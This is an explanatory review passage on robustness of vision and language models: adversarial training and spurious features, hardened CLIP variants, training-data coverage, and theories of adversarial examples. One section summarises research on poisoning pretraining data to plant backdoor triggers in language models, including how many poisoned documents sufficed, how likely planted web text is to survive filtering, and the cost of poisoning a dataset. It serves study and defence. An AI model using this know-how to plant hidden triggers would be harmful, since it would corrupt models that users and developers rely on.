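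| Program | No attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack | Backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core number only | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Even split | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Even split, background three times as large | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Training against sufficiently strong L2 attacks would favour the even split over the core number alone, although the split is useless once the backgrounds change. Its output is then close to zero for every bird, and its average error is 1. Weaker attacks would not have this effect. With ε = 0.1, the even split has an error of 0.17 under an L2 attack, higher than the 0.10 for the core number alone.

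Moayeri and colleagues derive a general formula for linear models with normally distributed features and find the same pattern in a five-feature example. Training against L1 or L2 attacks increased reliance on spurious features as the attacks got stronger, while training against L∞ attacks did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale. The analysis treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, but in a photograph they are not separate, so experiments on real networks are needed to test whether the analysis applies to them.

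The researchers tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half trained against L2 attacks and half against L∞ attacks, alongside ordinary ones. On images with corruptions such as noise and blur, the adversarially trained networks' accuracy fell roughly in proportion to their lower ImageNet accuracy. These corruptions affect the object and the background alike, so the background still helps to identify the object. On ObjectNet, where people photographed objects in unusual arrangements, the networks' accuracy fell by more than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and the rotation of objects, so this result alone doesn't prove that backgrounds are responsible.

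ImageNet-9 isolates the effect of the background better. It includes images in which objects were cut out and pasted onto other backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same category or from random ones. When backgrounds changed from same-category to random, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and a ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks of size 5 lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten networks trained against L2 attacks lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks, as did five of the ten trained against L∞ attacks.

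Results were similar on *Waterbirds*, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. All ten L2 networks and six of the ten L∞ networks had a larger gap between usual and unusual backgrounds than the ordinary network did. The stronger effect of L2 training on both datasets fits the theory.

A spurious feature can also raise a model's measured robustness to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted the images in half of CIFAR-10's categories slightly red and those in the other half slightly green, and varied the share of exceptions. The more reliably the tint indicated the category, the more accurate the trained networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. High accuracy under attack on data like the training set can therefore come partly from a feature that will be useless on other data.

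### When perturbations reduce that reliance

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* identifies conditions under which the effect reverses. The researchers created artificial data with one core feature and one spurious feature. They varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the right answer and how well each feature separated the two answers. They fitted a linear classifier, perturbed the training data to mislead it, and fitted a second classifier to the perturbed data. The test data were balanced, so the spurious feature did not help predict the answer.

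When the spurious feature agreed with the right answer only moderately often in training, L∞ perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced data across a wide range of settings. When it agreed almost always, L∞ perturbations still helped if the core feature separated the answers better than the spurious feature did. If the spurious feature separated them better, both L∞ and L2 perturbations could make the second classifier worse. L2 perturbations produced no consistent gains in any of these conditions.

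A simplified example suggests why separation matters. An L∞ attack can move every feature by the same amount. Suppose the core feature averages +2 for one answer and −2 for the other, and the spurious feature averages +1 and −1. If the attack moves each average 0.5 towards zero, the core feature keeps 75% of its separation and the spurious feature keeps 50%. The core feature becomes relatively more useful, so training against the attack gives it more weight. If the spurious feature had the wider separation, training would shift weight towards it instead.

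This is compatible with the theory of Moayeri and colleagues, in which L∞ training increases reliance on spurious features only under certain conditions. The theory is hard to apply, however, because the experiments used linear classifiers and two artificial features, and the researchers say that separability is difficult to measure in real data. A developer with a set of road-sign photographs can't yet work out in advance whether adversarial training will help or harm.

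### What happens when developers harden CLIP

CLIP, the image-and-text model that did well on Polish road signs, already copes with many natural shifts, and several research groups have fine-tuned it on attacked images to make it robust to attacks too. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 vision-language models, including six of these hardened versions of CLIP. The hardened versions did worse than standard CLIP on two image sets. They scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, the set of unusually hard natural photographs, and 31.6% on RTA-100, which contains 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words attached.

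The words in RTA-100 are an attack, but unlike small perturbations they are large and easy to see. Maps of the image regions that influenced the answers showed that, for standard CLIP, the influence was concentrated on the text instead of the object. The hardened models' maps were more diffuse, but text still affected their answers. Jia and colleagues conclude that the robustness gained by fine-tuning against small perturbations does not carry over to these cases. SigLIP2, a newer family of models with a different training objective and different data, did best overall.

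The audit compares families of models, which may differ in size as well as training. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison by fine-tuning the same version of CLIP on ImageNet in several ways. In the table, "shifted sets" is the average over a set of sketches, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. "Hard photographs" is the average over ImageNet-A and a related set. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 4/255.

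| Model | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Hard photographs | ImageNet under attack | Shifted sets under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no fine-tuning | 68.35% | 62.60% | 52.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.30% | 60.43% | 39.35% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| WiSE-FT | 82.50% | 66.60% | 49.95% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| TeCoA | 66.80% | 47.20% | 11.65% | 31.20% | 21.90% |
| PMG-AFT | 68.50% | 51.47% | 15.40% | 33.60% | 23.87% |
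| GRACE | 82.30% | 63.10% | 34.00% | 32.40% | 25.97% |

TeCoA and PMG-AFT are methods for fine-tuning on attacked images, and TeCoA produced two of the six hardened models in the audit. Here, TeCoA reduced accuracy on hard photographs from 52% to 12%, which supports the audit's finding. Both methods also lowered CLIP's accuracy on the shifted sets by more than ten points.

The table also shows that robustness to natural shift did not bring robustness to attack. WiSE-FT, a method designed to preserve CLIP's robustness to natural shift, had the highest accuracy on the shifted sets but, like CLIP itself, failed on nearly every attacked image. Training to improve average performance on natural images does not target errors that only a deliberate search would find.

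Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, found the same with CARD-Deck, which ranked first on RobustBench's leaderboard for image corruptions. It was 83.5% accurate on a mixture of natural shifts and corruptions based on CIFAR-10, but 1.0% accurate on attacked versions of the ordinary test images. A small adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 64.6% on the same mixture and 49.4% under attack.

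Chopra and colleagues' method, GRACE, is designed to provide both kinds of robustness. It keeps the model close to the original by leaving CLIP's own parameters fixed and training small added components. Each training step uses PGD to create attacked images and searches for the small changes to the added components that would do the most harm. It then adjusts the components to reduce the resulting errors. Another part of the loss keeps an image's features similar with and without the attacks and component changes.

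GRACE averaged 63.10% accuracy on the shifted sets and 25.97% when Chopra and colleagues attacked those sets. It clearly improves on the older hardening methods, but the 63.10% average hides losses relative to the original CLIP. Accuracy rose by 10.3 points on ImageNetV2 and 1.0 on sketches, but fell by 9.8 on renditions and 18 on hard photographs. ImageNetV2 closely resembles ImageNet, so much of the gain there probably comes from fine-tuning on ImageNet. The tests under attack used only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and the full set might lower the robust accuracies.

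### Does robustness to attack survive a natural shift?

A recogniser that resists small perturbations on Austrian signs might not resist them on German ones. *OODRobustBench* measures this loss of robustness by attacking images that already differ from the training data. It covers 23 shifts, eight of them datasets such as ObjectNet and 15 of them synthetic corruptions. Li and colleagues used it to test 706 models, most of them adversarially trained.

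Average robust accuracy fell by 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against L2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the L∞ group fell from 70.7% to 44.4% in robust accuracy and from 93.2% to 76.0% in accuracy on unattacked images. It therefore kept 82% of its accuracy on unattacked images but only 63% of its robust accuracy.

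For most shifts, models' robust accuracy on familiar images closely predicted their robust accuracy on shifted images (linear fit, r² above 0.9). Gains in robust accuracy on familiar images therefore usually carry over to shifted ones, but often only in part. For example, ten extra points of robust accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images were associated with about one extra point on ImageNet images with simulated fog.

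Li and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robust accuracy on familiar images. Its predicted robust accuracy under shift was 66% on CIFAR-10 with the L∞ limit, 71% on CIFAR-10 with the L2 limit, and 43% on ImageNet. No existing model is close to perfect, so these figures extrapolate far beyond the data. They suggest that robustness from current training methods transfers poorly more strongly than they suggest a fixed upper bound.

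Some models also fell far below the trend. One lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points, and dropped from 22nd to 57th place in the benchmark's overall ranking. A developer who looked only at the ordinary leaderboard would have missed this.

Robustness does not transfer reliably between attacks either. The benchmark includes six attacks that differ from those in training. Two use a larger size limit or a different norm, and the other four change images in other ways, such as altering colours or warping shapes. The same three groups of models lost an average of 18, 42 and 22 points. Robust accuracy under the attack used in training predicted results for other size limits and norms fairly well, but for CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks, it predicted almost nothing about robustness to warped images. A network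 trained on warped images had a robust accuracy of 0.1% under the standard L∞ attack.

### When to expect transfer

Adversarial training can improve accuracy under natural shift. Taori and colleagues report that an adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and was 5.7 points more accurate there than its ordinarily trained counterpart. A painting of a dog, like those in ImageNet-R, keeps the dog's shape but changes its texture. Small adversarial perturbations also disturb fine texture more than overall shape, so training against them may have made the network rely more on shape.

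However, TeCoA lowered CLIP's accuracy on the same kind of shift, from 77.6% to 57.2% on ImageNet-R. The starting model probably explains much of why the results differ, because CLIP was already good at recognising renditions and had more accuracy to lose. In experiments with a smaller CLIP model, Chopra and colleagues found that methods that moved the parameters further from their original values tended to reduce accuracy more on unfamiliar tasks (a correlation of −0.82).

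Gains also extend to audio. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training helped models trained on recordings of individual birds identify species in general soundscape recordings. This is a substantial natural shift, since a soundscape recorder picks up all the sounds around it.

Adversarial training is therefore most likely to help when the natural change resembles the perturbations used in training, as with neighbouring video frames, and when the model loses little accuracy on ordinary inputs. It is more likely to hurt when a spurious feature is easy to learn and stops being useful in the new setting, or when the training overwrites useful knowledge from pretraining. For the sign company, an adversarially trained recogniser might classify signs more consistently from frame to frame. There is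 little reason to expect it to recognise an unfamiliar German pictogram, and it could do worse if it had come to rely on typical Austrian roadsides.

The evidence gives no reason to expect a system that is robust to natural shift to resist attacks without training or another defence aimed at them. The company could learn almost nothing about resistance to attacks from high accuracy on unaltered German signs. If it needs a recogniser that resists attacks in Germany, it has to run those attacks on German photographs.

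## How does training data affect robustness?

ImageNet models usually lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a close copy of ImageNet's test set. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web images with their captions, lost only about 6 points. Years of research on training techniques had produced no comparable gain in robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated the cause in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

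CLIP differs from earlier models in several ways at once. It has two feature extractors, one for images and one for text, and instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels it learns to match each image with its own caption. For a batch of *N* images and captions, let *s*ᵢⱼ be the similarity between the features of image *i* and those of caption *j*. The loss for image *i* is then

$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}}}$$

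This *contrastive loss* is low if the image's features are close to those of its own caption and far from those of the other captions. To classify a new image, a developer writes a short text, or prompt, for each category, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP picks the prompt whose features best match the image's, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels.

OpenAI had ruled out the size and design of the network in its own tests. Five possible causes of the robustness remained: the number of training images, the distribution of those images, the captions used in training, the prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss.

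### Isolating the cause

Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images as the explanation. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of a training set, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. A random half of a dataset contains about the same mix of objects, styles and backgrounds as the whole, so the model has fewer examples of everything. Its accuracy falls on familiar images, and its accuracy on shifted images falls by about as much as the baseline predicts.

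To test the effect of captions, researchers have to train on the same images once with labels and once with captions. No suitable dataset existed, so Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions. They used the web addresses of Flickr pictures listed in an old release of ImageNet to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. For 94% of these images, the text contained the name of the correct category.

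They then trained one ResNet-50 on the captions, as CLIP does, and another on the labels as an ordinary classifier. On most natural shifts, the two models fell on roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Training on captions gave lower ImageNet accuracy than training on labels, 31.5% against 48.7%. Starting the caption model from the text half of OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

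CLIP-style training on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, improves effective robustness. Another experiment tested whether training on the same images with almost no language would have the same effect. The researchers took a network that had learned from the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and fine-tuned it as a classifier. They got the labels by searching the captions for category names, which produced a usable label for only 11% of the images. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained with all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness.

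Prompts affected accuracy but did not explain the robustness. The researchers ran over a hundred tests with different wordings, some with random words around the category name. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only in the way that random guessing does. Suppose an ordinary model scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2. If it guesses at random half the time, it scores about 37.5% and 31.5%. If the shift multiplies every ordinary model's odds of being correct by the same factor, a model with 37.5% accuracy on ImageNet should score only about 25% on ImageNetV2. The guessing model therefore seems about 6 points more robust, although it is less accurate on both tests than the original model.

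The contrastive loss was not the cause either. Models trained on ImageNet images with several other contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness gain. Language helps indirectly, because web images come with text, so developers can collect a varied set without labelling it. The experiments provide convincing evidence against other causes but are less informative about which properties of the distribution help. The researchers credit its diversity, but YFCC differs from ImageNet in many ways, and they did not vary diversity on its own.

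Language models follow a similar pattern. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on test tasks such as common-sense questions. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a long way, while changing the model's size or replacing the usual transformer design with a very different one called Mamba had little effect. Two models trained on the same data should therefore do about equally well on the test tasks once they reach the same loss on general text. This is only indirect evidence about robustness, because the study did not use matched pairs of familiar and shifted tests.

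### Generalisation or coverage?

CLIP's training data could help it recognise sketches in two ways. The model might learn from varied photographs what dogs have in common, and so recognise a sketch of a dog without having seen any sketches. Or the training data might already include sketches, in which case a test on sketches uses a familiar kind of image. The second case is an example of *domain contamination*, where training data contains the kind of data that a test treats as unseen.

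Removing duplicates does not solve this problem, because a dataset without a copy of one particular sketch can still contain millions of others. Researchers had already deleted near-copies of test images from a large web dataset, and CLIP models trained on the rest still did well. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that at least 6.4% of the images in that reduced dataset were drawings, paintings or other renditions, and they set out to remove all such images.

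They started with about 200 million images from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, after near-duplicates had been removed. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural (fine, realistic texture), rendition (flat or simplified texture) or ambiguous. They used these labels to train domain classifiers, which sort images by style. They made the classifiers strict enough that, in a validation sample, the "natural" and "rendition" labels were each correct for 98% of the images that received them.

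The classifiers found 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Renditions made up 7.9% of the collection by this count, but their true share is probably higher, because the strict settings left 64% of the images in the ambiguous group. Ordinary settings gave an estimate of 13.9%. For ImageNet's training set, the strict settings gave 0.4% and the ordinary settings 1.2%.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each. They cleaned the test sets because, in several, at least 5% of the images came from the wrong group. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned sets.

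| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained only on natural images was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more natural images would reduce it. In a separate test sample, about 5% of the images the filter labeled natural were something else. Any renditions it missed would have helped the natural-only model, so a perfect filter might have lowered that model's accuracy further.

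Renditions in the training data account for much of CLIP's success on sketches and paintings, but not for its small loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2. ImageNetV2 consists of photographs, and on a group of photographic test sets that included it, the natural-only model had the same effective robustness as CLIP models trained on the full mixture. Web photographs might cover whatever separates ImageNetV2 from ImageNet, or they might teach the model something more general, and filtering by style can't show which explanation is right.

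Replacing 13 million of the 57 million natural images (23%) with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Natural images also helped a little with renditions, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. The paper is inconsistent about the best mix for overall performance. Its text recommends one to three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption gives one to three renditions per natural image. An equal mix falls within both ranges.

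### Kinds of image the model has not seen

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled which styles and categories each of their CLIP models was trained on. They added images from DomainNet, which has the same categories in several styles, to a dataset of mostly photographs. The table shows accuracy on sketches from one group of categories.

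| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other categories on the answer list | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of categories not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| Photographs and other styles, plus sketches that include the tested categories | 44.3% |

Generalisation and coverage both improved accuracy on sketches. Training on other styles, such as clip art and paintings, raised it by 10.6 points, even though the training data contained no DomainNet sketches. This was about 43% of the gain when the training data included sketches of the tested categories.

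Partial coverage was slightly worse than none when the extra sketches showed other possible answers. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, treating every sketch as one of the categories it had seen in sketch form. Accuracy rose to 36.9% when they used sketches of categories that were not possible answers, which supports this explanation. The sign company could run into the same problem if it added photographs of only ten types of German sign, because the recogniser might learn to read every German-looking sign as one of those ten.

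For some styles, training on the others hardly helped. In one experiment with simple doodles, a model recognised 50.7% of doodles from categories it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from categories it had not. Measurements inside a similar network showed that it used fewer shared features and neurons for doodles than for the other styles. Training on photographs of a category therefore did little to help it recognise doodles of that category.

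CLIP models also did better than ordinary classifiers in these experiments, possibly because captions contain more information than labels. This qualifies Fang and colleagues' finding that language makes little difference. However, more varied training data made both kinds of model more robust.

OpenAI's CLIP is harder to test on unseen kinds of image because its training data are not public. As one substitute, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Each dataset had a score for how much its images and category names differed from ImageNet's, and results tended to be worse on datasets with higher scores (a correlation of −0.76).

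They also made CLIP partly "unlearn" DomainNet by training it until its features for those images resembled its features for random noise. Accuracy on sketches fell to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model that had the same extra training without the unlearning. Accuracy on ImageNet fell much less, from 52.0% to 48.8%. When they then fine-tuned the unlearned model on ImageNet, most existing methods for preserving CLIP's robustness did poorly on the least familiar datasets. WiSE-FT, for example, raised ImageNet accuracy to 72.9% but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R's renditions from 52.7% to 43.0%.

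This supports the view that such methods depend on what CLIP was trained on. However, unlearning data only roughly approximates never having trained on it. The procedure clearly left some knowledge of sketches in the model, which still recognised 45.5% of them, and it also did some damage to the model's general performance.

### Covering what the system will meet

For many products, coverage is what the customer needs. A driver in Germany doesn't care whether the recogniser can work out the meaning of an unfamiliar sign or has seen thousands like it. Training on German signs brings the training distribution P closer to the distribution in use, Q, which removes part of the shift. The experiments by Kempf and colleagues support this approach, since the mixture that included sketches of the tested categories did better than every mixture without them.

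However, developers can only cover what they foresee. A speed-limit assistant must stay reliable for 14 years, and in that time countries may introduce signs that appear in no dataset today. Varied training data may help with these signs, but the doodle example suggests that it may not help much.

Broader training data also makes robustness harder to measure. Once the data includes German signs, a high score on them is good evidence that the recogniser works in Germany, but only weak evidence that it works elsewhere. A developer who wants to know how it handles unfamiliar signs can leave one country's signs out of training, test on them, and add them back for the final version. Holding out only one country is not enough, because Zhao and colleagues got very different results for Poland and Germany.

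### Training data as a point of attack

Attackers may be able to tamper with a model's training data if it comes from the web, where anyone can publish. *Data poisoning* means planting material in training data to change what a model learns. The aim is often a *backdoor*, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase or a small mark on a road sign. A model with a backdoor can still have high clean accuracy, because ordinary test data don't contain the trigger.

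*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) was the largest study of poisoned pretraining data up to that time. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more ordinary text. They also added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

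For models of every size tested, 250 malicious documents were enough to poison the model, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Experiments with fine-tuning also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

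The study does not establish how serious the threat is in practice. Gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass a model's safety training. It is also unclear whether the same number of documents would work on larger models. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

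Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied two obstacles that an attacker faces. Planted text must first get through the collection and filtering of web pages. They estimated the chance of this for a typical page by multiplying the probability that outsiders can add text to the page, the probability that the collected text includes the addition, and the probability that the page passes the filters:

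$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

The chance for any one page is small, at 0.13%, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training set. The effect must also last through later training. Planted claims clearly changed which of two brands pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters favoured. After the models were trained to follow instructions, the smallest kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

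Adding clean data can, however, make poisoned data more harmful. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor when mixed with similar clean examples, apparently because the model learns from the contrast to associate the behaviour with the trigger. A developer who examines each batch of data separately can therefore miss the danger. The effect occurred even in a small image classifier trained on data with some wrong labels.

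Attackers can also poison image datasets. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M for about $60. Some web datasets consist of links, and the content behind a link can change after the dataset's compilers have checked it.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This helps only if the developer checks the parts of the data or model that reveal the poisoning.

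### What a developer can check

Checking coverage starts with a list of the conditions the system will meet. For the sign company, these include the country, type of sign, light, weather and camera. The company can label a few thousand images by hand and train a classifier to sort the rest, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for style. The company should count combinations as well as single conditions, because a dataset with plenty of German signs and night photographs may contain no German signs at night. Twenty-four types of sign, two countries, day and night, and three kinds of weather already give 288 combinations.

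Training images can look similar to a set of test photographs and still cover it poorly, because the photographs may require answers that the model has hardly learned. In the tests by Son and colleagues, a score based only on how the images differed from ImageNet had almost no correlation with results (−0.10), while one based only on the category names had a much stronger correlation (−0.61).

Labels need checking by category, because a low overall error rate can hide a category whose labels are mostly wrong. Counting the images in each category is also useful. The text search that Fang and colleagues used on YFCC found 280,351 images for one category and only one for another. Test labels need the same care, because some test images that were supposed to be natural were actually renditions.

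Removing duplicates saves computation and keeps copies of training images out of the test set. CLIP models trained on the deduplicated LAION collection performed about as well as models trained on the full one, which was twice the size. Deduplication can also change what a model learns. In *LLMs on the Line*, models trained on a deduplicated text collection followed a slightly different curve from models trained on the original. Deduplication offers little protection against poisoning, since in tests by Graf and colleagues a deduplication filter did not affect the survival of planted text.

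Random inspection is good at finding common problems but poor at finding planted data. If one image in 10,000 is poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one, and the developer would still have to recognise it. Developers can search more efficiently by recording where each item came from and concentrating on the riskiest sources. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text that outsiders have added.

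## How does the feature extractor affect robustness?

The sign company will probably download a pretrained feature extractor and adapt it to road signs. The head receives only the features, so it can't recover anything the extractor has lost. If a small perturbation to the image changes the features enough, the head's answer changes too.

### Useful features that a tiny change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, the paper that *Distill* debated in August 2019, trace adversarial examples to features that help to predict the right answer but that people can't perceive. Suppose a classifier has two possible answers, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and a feature φ turns each image into a number that averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the right answer:

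$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,\varphi(x)\,]>0$$

It is robust if this still holds when an attacker makes the most harmful allowed change δ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful on unaltered images but fails under attack. In an invented example, 1,000 pixels scattered over the image have an average brightness 2 above normal for one answer and 2 below for the other, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 20, so a single pixel is barely informative and a person would not notice the difference. Averaging the pixels reduces the standard deviation to about 0.63, and a classifier that checks the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each pixel by 8 can move the average from +2 to −6, which makes the classifier wrong practically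 every time. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered images, so it does not discourage such features.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real models use non-robust features, which are predictive patterns that small perturbations can change. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose a wrong category, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary model predict that category, and relabelled the image to match. An image labelled "frog" might therefore still look like a dog to a person. When the wrong categories were chosen at random, a new model trained only on these images was 63.3% accurate on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

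They also tried a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a frog. A model that learned from the visible dogs would call real dogs frogs and get nearly everything wrong. The new model was 43.7% accurate, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. Goh estimated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. Leakage is less likely to explain the accuracy when the labels follow a fixed rule, because the visible features then consistently point to the wrong answer.

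### Attacks that work on only one model

Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples may have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these *adversarial bugs* in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. To find these bugs, they trained the same network several times from different random starting values. The copies should learn much the same predictive features, so a perturbation that manipulates such a feature should affect all of them. A perturbation that fools only the model under attack probably exploits an irregularity in that model's decision boundary.

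The researchers repeated the relabelling experiment, then ran it again with perturbations designed to fool one copy and leave the others unaffected. The table shows the new models' accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

| Wrong labels | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues, perturbations that fool one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.3% | 62.0% | 11.3% |
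| Fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

The models in the last column learned almost nothing, which is good evidence that some successful attacks don't involve predictive features. Such attacks made up a large share only when the attacker could make only very small changes. With changes of up to 1/255 per colour value, 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 had little effect on four other copies. At 8/255, the usual limit, only 0.2% had so little effect. The bugs are probably still there at 8/255, since PGD seems to mostly change predictive features when the limit is large enough to allow it.

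A defence can fix one weakness and leave the other. *Sharpness-aware minimisation*, which trains a model to tolerate small changes to its own parameters, removed many of the bugs but did not make predictive features harder to manipulate. The L∞ change needed to manipulate one averaged 0.013 with or without it, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained model gave it the same features as the original. Anything that this model ignored no longer predicted the label. Ordinary training on the altered images produced some robustness, but not as much as adversarial training. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy under attack at 3/255 was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the original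 images. At 8/255 it fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained model. They found that the new model still used non-robust features, even though the images had been made with a robust model.

### More features than dimensions

A different explanation concerns how a network stores its features. In this research, a feature is a meaningful property, such as "has a red border", that the network represents as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but a network can represent more properties than that if their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this *superposition*, and it works fairly well as long as each image has only a few of the properties. ResNet-18, for example, has to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 categories using 512 numbers.

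Let *a*ᵢ be the strength of property *i* in an image and *v*ᵢ its direction, with length 1. If *h* is the network's list of internal numbers, reading off property *j* gives

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from other properties. Suppose property *j* overlaps with 2,500 others by 0.04 each. If an image has five of them at a strength of 1, they add only 0.2 to the reading of *j*. An attacker who strengthens *j* itself by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the reading. If the attacker instead strengthens each of the 2,500 others by 0.01, the reading rises by 2,500 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 1, although the change has the same overall length (√2,500 × 0.01 = 0.5). The perturbation would look like noise to a person, because it combines traces of thousands of unrelated properties.

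*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on small artificial networks that compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each feature occurs less often. Across 30 networks trained with different feature frequencies, those with more superposition, meaning more features stored in the same 20 numbers, were generally more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training reduced both the vulnerability and the number of stored features, so superposition and vulnerability seem to affect each other.

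The evidence from a real image network, ResNet-18, is weaker. Gorton and Lewis could not adjust superposition in it, so they compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a network's internal numbers from a small set of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt these numbers more accurately for the adversarially trained versions, as one would expect if those had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis knew of no other explanation, but they couldn't test whether reducing superposition would make ResNet-18 more robust.

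In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted the most effective perturbation for a small artificial classifier from its weights, which determine how the directions for different answers overlap. The perturbations that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction as the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical, and random perturbations scored about 0). When attacks made for one network were tried on another, their success rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Interference between overlapping features could therefore produce attacks that work on many models as well as attacks that work on only one.

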